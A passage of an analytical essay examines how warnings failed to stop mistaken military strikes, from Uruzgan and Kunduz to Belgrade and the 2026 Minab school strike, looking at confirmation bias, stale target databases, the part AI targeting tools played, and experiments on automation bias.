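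The screeners also made mistakes. They counted 21 men and no women, although women had got out with the men to pray at about 6:17. The lead screener found the prayer suspicious because she had been taught in training that insurgents pray before an attack.

The lead screener was right about the most important fact of the morning, though. Shortly before 7:00, two fighter jets flew noisily over the area and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether they were trying to get around his position (flanking) or just avoiding a fight. At about 7:10, the screener wrote that they seemed to be "evading the area", and then that they were too far from the troops to be flanking. The coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell. Nobody passed her assessment to the controller, and she didn't know that.

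The pilot told investigators that treating the vehicles as a threat was "the most conservative call" because it kept the troops safe. A separate Air Force inquiry found that he had rightly reported the vehicles' position and direction and left the interpretation to the ground commander, who knew the area. But the ground commander didn't know that the analysts disagreed with him, which weakens that defence.

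The last chance to prevent the strike came at Kandahar, where a more experienced duty officer took over at 7:35, saw that the vehicles were moving away, and fetched the unit's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan asked for the distance to the troops, which a sergeant measured as 12.8 kilometres. Cowan told the commander that there were insufficient grounds for an airstrike and recommended a show of force instead. He had seen no hostile act or intent in the video, and he reasoned that anyone who looked like a child in such a poor picture must be fairly young.

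A colonel at the next headquarters up had just called to press for a strike. He believed the vehicles were closing in on Khod, and later admitted to investigators that he had overlooked the direction marker on the video. The Kandahar commander still accepted an offer of Apache helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. This completed the first three of the four steps to a catch.

But the ground commander didn't know about the plan. He believed the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while one helicopter pilot estimated about three hours. His satellite radio was probably off to save the battery. To contact him, Kandahar had to type a message to the drone crew, whose pilot would radio the controller, who would ask the commander to turn on a satellite phone. At 8:43, the commander cleared two other helicopters to attack. He said he had warned Kandahar beforehand, but the duty officer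 there said they would have stopped the strike if he had. The log available to investigators ended at 6:50, so they couldn't determine whether he had given the warning.

Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that the helicopter crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothes, a sign that women were in the convoy. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), Major General Timothy McHale found during the army's inquiry that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force, and that the command posts had failed to analyse the information they had. Four officers received reprimands.

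McHale also concluded that the strike fell within the rules of engagement but violated the intent of the commanding general's directive on airstrikes. In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, Holder (2021) uses Uruzgan to examine governments' claims that the law of war protects civilians well enough. The case fits those claims poorly because the rules allowed a strike that the lawyer on duty had advised against.

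### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

In Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, the crew of another AC-130 flew above the target, but they too knew it only through their sensors and a radio description. Afghan forces wanted support against a building the Taliban had taken over. The crew instead fired on a trauma hospital about 400 metres away, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders).

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the first errors to reporters that November. The crew had taken off in a hurry without a normal briefing or the no-strike list, and an equipment failure in flight cut off the aircraft's video link and electronic messages. The crew then moved away from the city because they thought someone had fired a missile at them. At that distance, their targeting system placed the coordinates in an empty field. They looked for the nearest large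 building that fitted the description and found the hospital.

The crew had a good chance to notice that the hospital was the wrong building, because when the aircraft came closer, the same coordinates led its sensors to the correct one. They noticed the mismatch and asked the ground controller to describe the target again. Neither he nor the ground commander could see either building, and his description fitted both. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* records that the crew then aimed the weapons at the hospital again.

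The crew asked a sensible question of a controller who had no way to answer it, so it is a little unfair to say that the crew objected and the controller overruled it. Campbell put more of the blame on the crew. He said they had fixed on the physical description and stopped relying on the coordinates, and that they had seen no hostile activity at the hospital.

A minute before firing, the crew sent the MSF hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Comparing them with the no-strike list could have stopped the strike, but the headquarters staff, who had the list, did not notice that the hospital was on it.

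The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. From 2:19, MSF staff called several US officials to say that the hospital was under attack. At first it was unclear who was firing, and the message had to pass through several levels of command. According to Central Command, the ground commander realised the mistake and halted the strike at about 2:38. Campbell said instead that the aircraft had already stopped firing by the time the commander realised the mistake. If he was right, MSF's calls did not shorten the attack.

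Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the inquiry, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. They blamed human error, compounded by process and equipment failures. Central Command also cited fatigue in its summary. Sixteen service members faced possible administrative or disciplinary action. The investigators counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff, and said it still had to determine whether the report answered its outstanding questions.

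### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The drone crew in Uruzgan had one aircraft and a narrow view. In the Kabul case, a strike cell in Qatar had as many as six Reaper drones and followed one car for eight hours. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul's airport, and intelligence suggested that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla.

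Jones (2021), in *‘People’s Lives Are in Your Hands’*, gives the timeline from a briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command. Just before 9 a.m., a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the cell had linked to the Islamic State. Over the day the driver, a 43-year-old aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, drove passengers around the city and loaded and unloaded large containers. At 4:51 p.m., the car was about two miles from the airport, the closest it had been, and the cell ordered a strike. Two minutes later a missile hit the parked car, killing Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children.

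The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. His public summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributed the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law of war. He told reporters that a child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, which is about when the cell ordered the strike. According to Stars and Stripes, he said the child was "100% not obvious" and a viewer would have had to be looking for one.

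Critics thought this far too lenient. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that, with nine seconds left before launch, the video showed two children as well as four adults, as Said himself told the New York Times. The cell had also misread ordinary events all day, taking a laptop bag for a sign of a bomb plot and containers of water for explosives. It didn't know that one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of the American aid group that employed him. The essay, written by a former official who had watched many hours of drone footage, asks why nobody trained to spot children was watching for them after two decades of complaints about children's deaths.

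Said may well be right that the child was hard to see, but this hardly answers the critics. It excuses the people at the screens more than the procedure they followed, because if only a person looking for a child will see one, someone needs to be assigned to look.

The two sides also differ about how unusual the strike was. Said stressed the short time and the very high threat. Jones spoke to a civilian drone pilot who considered eight hours a short watch, since crews observe some targets for weeks or months. However, a longer watch helps only if someone is still asking whether the car is the right one. Janes reported that Said told reporters the intelligence was probably sound, but the link between it and that particular house and car had broken down. The military never tracked the Corolla it was meant to find. Six drones gave the cell more views of the wrong car, and Ahmadi's movements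 alone could not show that the intelligence was about someone else.

Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts working elsewhere had indications that children were present, but that a communications breakdown kept the warning from reaching the operators in time. Said, who was vague because of classification, seemed to confirm this.

The military knew of civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the morning after the strike, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report*, which cites pages from a first investigation that the Times obtained in 2023. The Pentagon acknowledged the casualties only in mid-September, after the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had called the strike "righteous".

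### Ramadi and the value of a better picture

The first Kabul investigation also blamed the cameras' limited view, which trees and a courtyard overhang had obstructed. Airwars (2023), a British group that tracks civilian harm, noted this when it compared the strike with older military files. One of those files comes close to a test of picture quality. On 12 November 2015 in Ramadi, Iraq, people watching the video thought they saw a man dragging "an unknown heavy object". The Ramadi strike killed a child. Reviewers who watched the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television could see that the object was a smaller person moving with the first.

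The reviewers watched the same footage, so the evidence had been there before the strike. The larger screen probably helped, but the reviewers were also checking an allegation that a civilian had died, while the first viewers were looking for fighters. A fair test would show the footage on the larger screen to people who hadn't heard the allegation. Without that test, no one can say how much of the correction came from the larger screen.

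Longer observation didn't prevent a similar error in Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016. The coalition watched a building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, according to Airwars. The strike killed at least seven civilians.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 1 April 2024

The Israeli military published the findings of its inquiry into this strike four days later. World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, had moved aid by truck to a warehouse in central Gaza. Israeli forces watching through a drone's camera saw a gunman on one of the trucks and then a second armed man. When the charity's own cars left the warehouse, a commander wrongly assumed that the gunmen were inside them and belonged to Hamas. An officer also thought that a person getting into a car had a rifle, but it was probably a bag. Shortly after 11 p.m., the drone hit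 three cars one after another in about four minutes and killed seven aid workers.

The charity had agreed its movements with the military in advance, but the plan did not reach the people operating the drone. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the camera did not pick it up at night. By the military's account, liaison officers tried to phone the convoy after the first gunman appeared, then tried through the charity's headquarters, and both attempts failed. Calling was the right idea, because the convoy could have explained who the armed men were, but the forces went ahead with the strike without reaching it.

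The Associated Press reported at the time that a colonel had approved the strikes based on one major's observation, although army rules required more than one reason to treat someone as a target. The inquiry called the strikes a serious violation of procedure, and the military dismissed two officers. Nobody seems to have reconsidered after the first hit, even though survivors moved from one car to another before the next missile.

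Australia, which had lost a citizen in the attack, sent the retired air chief marshal Mark Binskin to review the Israeli response. He concluded that Israeli forces had not knowingly targeted the charity, and that confirmation bias had probably made the misidentification worse. But he depended on the Israeli military for access, and the public still has no minute-by-minute transcript like the one from Uruzgan. The published findings include no record of anyone in the drone team voicing a doubt that night.

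### Where each warning failed

Most of the cases contain several chances to stop the strike, and those chances failed at different steps. In the table, "unreported" means someone had the information but did not get it to the people deciding on the strike.

| Case | What someone saw, knew or could have seen | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | Women among the passengers | Unnoticed |
| Uruzgan | Vehicles moving away from the troops | Unreported |
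| Uruzgan | Children beside the vehicles | Not acted on, after a weakened report |
| Uruzgan | Lawyer's advice against a strike | Too late |
| Kunduz | Target coordinates matching the no-strike list | Unnoticed |
| Kunduz | Sensors pointing to another building | Not acted on |
| Kunduz | Calls from the hospital | Too late |
| Kabul | Child in the video | Unnoticed |
| Kabul | CIA indications of children | Too late |
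| Ramadi | Child beside the man | Unnoticed |
| World Central Kitchen | A bag, not a rifle | Unnoticed |
| World Central Kitchen | The agreed convoy plan | Unreported |

Some of these labels are debatable. The Kunduz crew did act on its doubt by asking the controller, but the controller's answer led it to aim its weapons at the wrong building again. At Kandahar, the commander acted on the lawyer's advice, and the strike went ahead because his decision did not reach the people on the ground.

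In 7 of the 12 rows, someone had the right information before the attack was over. This share can't be used to estimate the rate in other strikes, because spoken doubts often leave no record. The Uruzgan screeners typed their doubts, so the table doesn't show that the crew had an unusual number of doubters around it.

The rows suggest that sharper eyesight alone would not have changed several of these strikes. The lead screener in Uruzgan could already see which way the vehicles were going but lacked a way to tell the controller.

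### How a first label steers a crew

Once a crew has a label for what it is watching, confirmation bias can strengthen that label through a series of readings that each seem reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, helps to explain how:

new odds = old odds × P(sight, if fighters) / P(sight, if civilians)

The ratio at the end measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. Afghan villagers pray at dawn about as reliably as insurgents do, so the ratio for a dawn prayer is close to 1 and the odds should hardly change. Suppose a crew starts with a 20% belief that a group consists of fighters, or odds of 1 to 4. It then sees six things that are equally likely from fighters and villagers, but treats each as 1.5 times likelier from fighters. None of these six errors would have looked outrageous, but together they raise the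 odds to 0.25 × 1.5⁶, or about 2.8, which is a probability of 74%. The crew's belief should have stayed at 20%, because nothing it saw helped distinguish fighters from villagers.

The Uruzgan transcript is full of such steps. When the men stopped to pray, the sensor operator said that this was what the Taliban do. When a third vehicle joined the others, it became a "grouping of forces". The crew also explained away the absence of visible weapons. The pilot said that the men wrapped them in their clothes, and later the crew supposed that they had left them in the vehicles. This is a mistake in logic as well as in judgment, because if a visible rifle makes it more likely that a man is a fighter, hours without one must make it at least slightly less likely. When an investigator asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, he answered that it could have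 travelled north.

Talk within a crew can make its members more certain of a label, partly because they repeat each other's guesses and then hear the repetition as agreement. The pilot remarked that he would make a radio call and then find that the screeners had typed the same thing. He took this as a sign that they shared his view, but they doubted much of it. After the first report of a possible rifle, the crew went from calling the people "individuals" and "passengers" to calling them "MAMs", for military-age males. By 8:06, the controller was asking to be told "as soon as" the vehicles turned towards Khod, and the pilot answered in the same terms.

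The crew had doubts but often voiced them only on its own intercom. At about 7:20, the pilot said to his colleagues that he could not tell where the vehicles were heading, but he reported to the controller that the road seemed to be trending south.

The label also lost its qualifications as it moved between units. The ground commander had asked for aircraft in case of an attack. The helicopter unit logged the request as troops already in contact with the enemy, and its crews took off in a hurry to save a team they knew. One of their messages mentioned trucks with heavy weapons, which the drone crew had never identified. The label in Kabul came from a report about a Corolla. In The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, Micah Zenko said that the threat of another bombing had primed everyone to look for a car bomb, and that having little time encouraged mental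 shortcuts.

Another possible explanation, besides bias, is that the Uruzgan pilot cared more about the danger to American troops than about the danger to strangers. His idea of a "conservative" call suggests that he might have reported the vehicles as a threat even if he had judged the odds correctly. A colleague who argues for the innocent explanation may help someone who overestimates the threat, but someone who sees the odds clearly and accepts more risk to civilians needs a stricter rule about when to fire. Both problems seem to be present in the transcripts, and they are hard to separate because a frightened crew has reason both to overestimate the threat and to accept more risk to civilians.

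Most of the remedies have been of the first kind. After Uruzgan, McHale recommended that the military stop using the term "military-age male", and later Army guidance warned that words like "flanking" can lead to unfounded assumptions about intent. According to Geographical Imaginations, the journalist Nick Turse found "military-age male" still in use in 2013. Said's recommendations after Kabul included procedures against confirmation bias and wider sharing of information between the strike cell and supporting units elsewhere. Zenko said that investigators had made the same recommendations many times after similar incidents.

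## When the target list is wrong: Belgrade 1999 and Minab 2026

The crews in Uruzgan and Kabul misread people they were watching. In Belgrade in 1999 and Minab in 2026, the target file was wrong before the attack began, and the weapons went to the locations listed in it. People who release a bomb or missile at stored coordinates have little chance of noticing such a mistake. The people who build and review the file have a much better chance, and in both cases at least one of them had noticed a problem.

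### The embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency, about 300 metres away. The fullest official explanations came from Thomas Pickering, a senior American diplomat who briefed the Chinese government that June, and George Tenet, the director of the CIA, who testified to a House committee in July.

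The CIA had proposed the target, the only one it nominated in the campaign. The agency had the right street address but no coordinates, so an intelligence officer worked them out by comparing house numbers on nearby streets, using three maps that didn't show the directorate. Soldiers learn this method for finding a rough position on land. It is far too imprecise for picking out one building to bomb, and it led the officer to the embassy.

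The no-strike check failed for a separate reason. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but American databases still placed it at the old address across the river. Reviewers at the US military's European Command then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry that an analyst had made from the same nomination, so the two matched. Pickering called the process circular and said nobody who might have recognised the building was consulted.

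One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the directorate's headquarters, but did not know that it was an embassy. In the days before the attack, the officer raised the question informally with colleagues and telephoned the task force in Naples that was preparing the strikes. On the day of the attack, the officer learned that the target was on that night's list and called Naples again. The people who took these calls processed targets, and none of them told a senior manager who could have removed the target from the list, so the strike went ahead.

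The warning went unheeded, but it was less alarming than it seems in hindsight. Someone told that a building might not be the right headquarters could assume that the worst outcome was a wasted bomb. If the officer had been able to say that the building was an embassy, one call would probably have been enough to stop the strike.

Haste doesn't explain much here either, because planners had about three weeks between working out the location and the strike. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China's government rejected the American explanation.

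### How a base became a school

The school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, satellite images show that the building was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. It was fenced off, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds. An Associated Press reconstruction archived by Airwars also dates the conversion to more than a decade ago. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the official American target database, kept labelling the building as military.

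On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the school shortly after 11 a.m. A teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute after the first. The staff had just learned of the war and were sending the children home. Many parents said they had 30 minutes or less between the school's first message and the strike.

ProPublica reported that President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March. Four days after he did so, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk strike and that outdated targeting data may have caused it. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting gave the Washington Post a similar account, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted.

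Counts of the dead differ, partly because Iranian officials revised theirs. The state broadcaster gave a toll of 40 within hours of the strike, and state media later reported 168. In April, the Minab prosecutor lowered the total to 156, consisting of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. CNN, citing state media, gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, which may be a garbled version of the earlier total of 168. The prosecutor counted 73 boys among the 120 pupils, although many reports describe a girls' school. The boys had their classes on the ground floor.

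### The note in the wrong tool

In 2019, an American analyst flagged the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, which planners use to develop strikes, and the note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database. Bloomberg reported this in June 2026 in a story that the Los Angeles Times also ran, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises it.

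The analyst had noticed the error and recorded it, which are normally the hardest things to get people to do with an old file. But the report went somewhere that the people who decide on strikes did not look. The analyst may well have assumed that it had reached them, much as the lead screener in Uruzgan did not know that her assessment had stopped with the mission coordinator.

The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, old imagery cannot be the whole explanation. By then the school had been separate from the base for at least about three years, and another analyst spotted the changes that same year. Anyone who compared a 2019 image with an earlier one should have been able to see that there was a school.

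Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* supports this reading. Its sources said that officials failed to recognise subtle changes in the satellite imagery, and that analysts either missed public information about the school or didn't add it to the database. Reuters found a school website and years of posts, in an investigation that The Business Standard republished as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The military label was older than the imagery, so a reviewer who read the label first had reason to mistake the school for another building on the naval base.

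The database makes such mistakes likely. Engineers built it in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Skilled people were also scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the military's early AI work, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

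### Alerts that commanders bypassed

The commanders also had a more general warning. CNN reported in July 2026 that the software planners use to develop targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that these alerts went unheeded, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, for CNN, adds that senior commanders decided not to heed them. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

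Such an alert is much less specific than the 2019 note because it concerns the age of the data, not what the building is used for. On an old list, it will presumably appear beside many targets. If 1,000 targets carry the alert and five are wrong, a commander who ignores it will be right 995 times and may come to regard it as a formality. Checking all 1,000 at two hours each would take 2,000 hours, or five eight-hour days for 50 analysts.

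That is a lot of work, but the United States chose the date of its attack. Nobody in Minab was threatening American troops, whereas the officers in Uruzgan believed the convoy was. Planners could have first checked the buildings in towns, where a mistake was likely to kill the most people, and postponed strikes on any they couldn't check. Surprise matters much less for an old building on the edge of a naval base than for a leader or a missile launcher.

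US doctrine includes an optional procedure, "target vetting," to check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone ordered vetting. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, and Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

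### Why several reviewers can miss the same error

Both buildings passed more than one review. If three reviewers each miss 20% of wrong targets and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of wrong targets (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three.

The misses are not independent when the reviewers work from one file. Suppose that for 100 of the 1,000 wrong targets, nothing in the file reveals the mistake, perhaps because the only image dates from before the change. Everyone who relies on the file will miss those 100. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the other 900, at random, which makes another 100. Taken singly, each still misses 20%, so a test of individual reviewers would show no difference. Together they do far worse:

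| Who reviews the targets | Wrong targets let through per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 |
| Three independent reviewers | 8 |
| Three reviewers with the same file | about 101 |
| Four reviewers with the same file | about 100 |
| Three with the same file and one with a separate source, who misses half of all errors | about 51 |

In general, if the file hides a share *c* of the errors and each reviewer misses a share *r* of the rest, then

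P(all *n* reviewers miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *rⁿ*

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so the result can never fall below *c*. In the last row of the table, the fourth person uses a separate source. That person misses half of all errors, while the others miss a fifth, but still stops about 50 more wrong targets than a better reviewer with the same file as the others would. Such a person might also object to many sound targets, which the table leaves out.

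In Belgrade, the reviewers checked the nominated coordinates against an entry derived from the nomination itself, so *c* was practically 1 for this kind of error, which is close to the worst case. A diplomat who had visited the embassy would have been a separate source. In Minab, if the image really dated from 2019, reviewers may have been able to see some sign of the school in the file. But a shared label can do nearly as much damage as a missing picture, because it gives every reviewer the same reason not to look closely. The 2019 note and the school's website were separate sources, and a few minutes with either might have been enough to catch the error.

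### What part AI played

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that officials mostly blamed human error in wartime, while outside observers worried about automation bias. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a post on the blog dolos, argues for human error in more detail. On this view, the building probably entered the database while it was still part of the base, and then went into a contingency plan for war with Iran. The software may have helped planners reach a thousand targets, but people had validated this one long before. Belgrade lends the argument some support, since people made a similar error in 1999 without AI.

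Critics put more weight on speed. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and suggests targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that operators have extremely little time to review the intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate. Lawfare considers bad data the likely cause of the strike and argues that AI spreads the effects of such data with unprecedented speed and scale.

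These accounts can both be right, because one is about where the error came from and the other is about why nobody stopped it. People mislabelled the building years before the war. It is harder to say whether software made reviewers less likely to notice. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but planners can prepare a list months ahead, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent reviewing a given file. No public source gives the review time for Minab.

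The best evidence for the critics comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings, though its headline goes further than they do. It reports that the military relied on the system for work that used to take human analysts hours. If so, the software may have replaced a review in which someone could have noticed the school. But "overreliance" could also mean that a person accepted a recommendation without opening the file, or that commanders trusted the list because a computer had produced it, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

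Belgrade complicates the argument about speed, since three weeks were not enough to save the embassy. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to consult a new source. The Minab planners had more reason to do so than the Belgrade planners, because the alerts showed which intelligence was old.

Semafor's sources made a bolder claim, that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can. This is plausible for software set up to compare old and new images or search the web for schools. But a system that takes its targets from the official database will accept a wrong label as easily as an analyst does. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who worked on the military's casualty files, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties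 often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies the existing work can make the same error faster.

### Fewer people to ask

Some of the staff whose job was to challenge such assumptions had gone by the time the war began. NPR, in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams, which helped with no-strike lists among other things, by 90%. According to an October letter from House members, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), Central Command's civilian-harm staff had reportedly fallen from more than ten people to one, and the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required the Pentagon to set up, from more than thirty to seven.

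It's uncertain whether a full staff would have saved the school. The wrong label had survived for years before the cuts, including a period when the new offices had most of their people. But no one was about to bomb Minab then. A specialist in schools and hospitals has most reason to go through the target list in the final weeks before a war, and would have brought a separate source of information to a file that others had reviewed for its military value.

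The letter also mentions a strike near a wedding in Kuhestak, Iran, on 1 September, which killed five civilians. This case is less relevant to target lists. According to the Washington Post, Navy aircraft fired six weapons at a communications complex and one missed. A better database would not have prevented the miss, though someone tracking local gatherings might have argued for striking at a different time.

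The military has been slow to examine its own error. Analysts finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike and found that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official said, however, that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. The investigating officer reportedly submitted a first version of the findings in April, and Central Command then held on to it. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

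According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it, and there is no sign of a release since. Nearly everything the public knows about the note, the alerts and the software therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom have an interest in blaming another office.

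The secrecy may also have affected later strikes. Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from the people involved and let only a handful of officers see it. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used that information to look for the same mistake elsewhere on their lists.

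## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

Officials blamed part of the failure at Minab on overreliance on AI, but no public record shows whether a reviewer accepted a recommendation without opening the file. Experiments suit this kind of question better because researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how many people follow it. They can also count how many people reject good advice, which investigators of a mistaken strike rarely have reason to look for.

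In the early 2000s, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied how operators use software to redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. In a 2004 paper on automation bias, she warned that people who accept a computer's solution as correct tend not to look for evidence against it.

The results of recent experiments seem to conflict on how common this is. In one, cadets seldom followed wrong advice. In another, most people changed their answer when a robot randomly disagreed with them. In a third, soldiers trusted a machine less than a human analyst. Much of the difference probably comes from whether participants could check the advice themselves.

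### When the answer is in the picture

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each. In most of these, they gave an answer, read a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and then kept or changed their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The researchers measured errors in the five easier rounds because participants could see enough of the aircraft in those rounds to work out the answer.

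Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The study also gives rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, which are about twice as high because they use a different denominator. The lower rates are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The trial counts confirm this. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should produce about 524 such trials, and the study's total is 516. The higher rates cover only trials with wrong advice. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI, but the adjustment changes little, as the table shows. Shares marked "about" assume that half of the advice was right.

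| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
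| Share of trials with correct advice | about 89% | about 90% |

The higher pair better indicates how often people fail to catch a wrong recommendation. Even this pair makes participants look slightly better than they were, because it includes trials in which they had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no correct answer to give up.

A more serious problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4% and 45.1%, almost certainly include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues conclude from these figures that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. But if only half of the trials had correct advice, people would have had to reject it about nine times out of ten to reach them, which is hard to believe of cadets who got 77% of the practice rounds right without help.

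If the cadets were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, about 200 of their 229 "rejections" were really agreement. In the other 30 or so, the AI was right and the cadet kept a wrong answer. Cadets accepted a correction about as often as they refused one. These estimates are very rough, but they suggest that the 45% figure greatly overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

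The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is better supported, though its cause is unclear. Civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain it. However, participants who knew more about AI or had more experience with it were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets were also volunteers who took part in 2025 for bonus points in a course, whereas the civilians took the survey in 2022.

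Australian officer cadets seem to have paid even less attention to a machine. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and others asked 81 cadets to play a gunner who protects colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon. In each 20-second clip, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had text labels like those that object-recognition software adds to video, and half of the labels were wrong. The first 54 cadets saw clear video, and the other 27 saw a darker, blurred version.

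The labels, even when accurate, made no statistically significant difference in either group, but the object in the stranger's hand made a large difference. For clear video of a person in uniform, the researchers' model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision if the person held a rifle and 32% if the person held an oddly shaped camera. In that second case, about two thirds of the cadets would have shot someone holding a camera. These estimates are evidence against the paper's description of the cadets as hesitant to pull the trigger. Most cadets were confident even when they were wrong.

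The lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that labels don't matter, especially in the blurred round, which had 27 participants. In that round, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. Even this difference was not significant, and it is the opposite of what one would expect, which suggests a good deal of noise. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. That was sensible when half of the labels were wrong, but they might respond differently to software that is right 95% of the time.

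### When there is nothing to check

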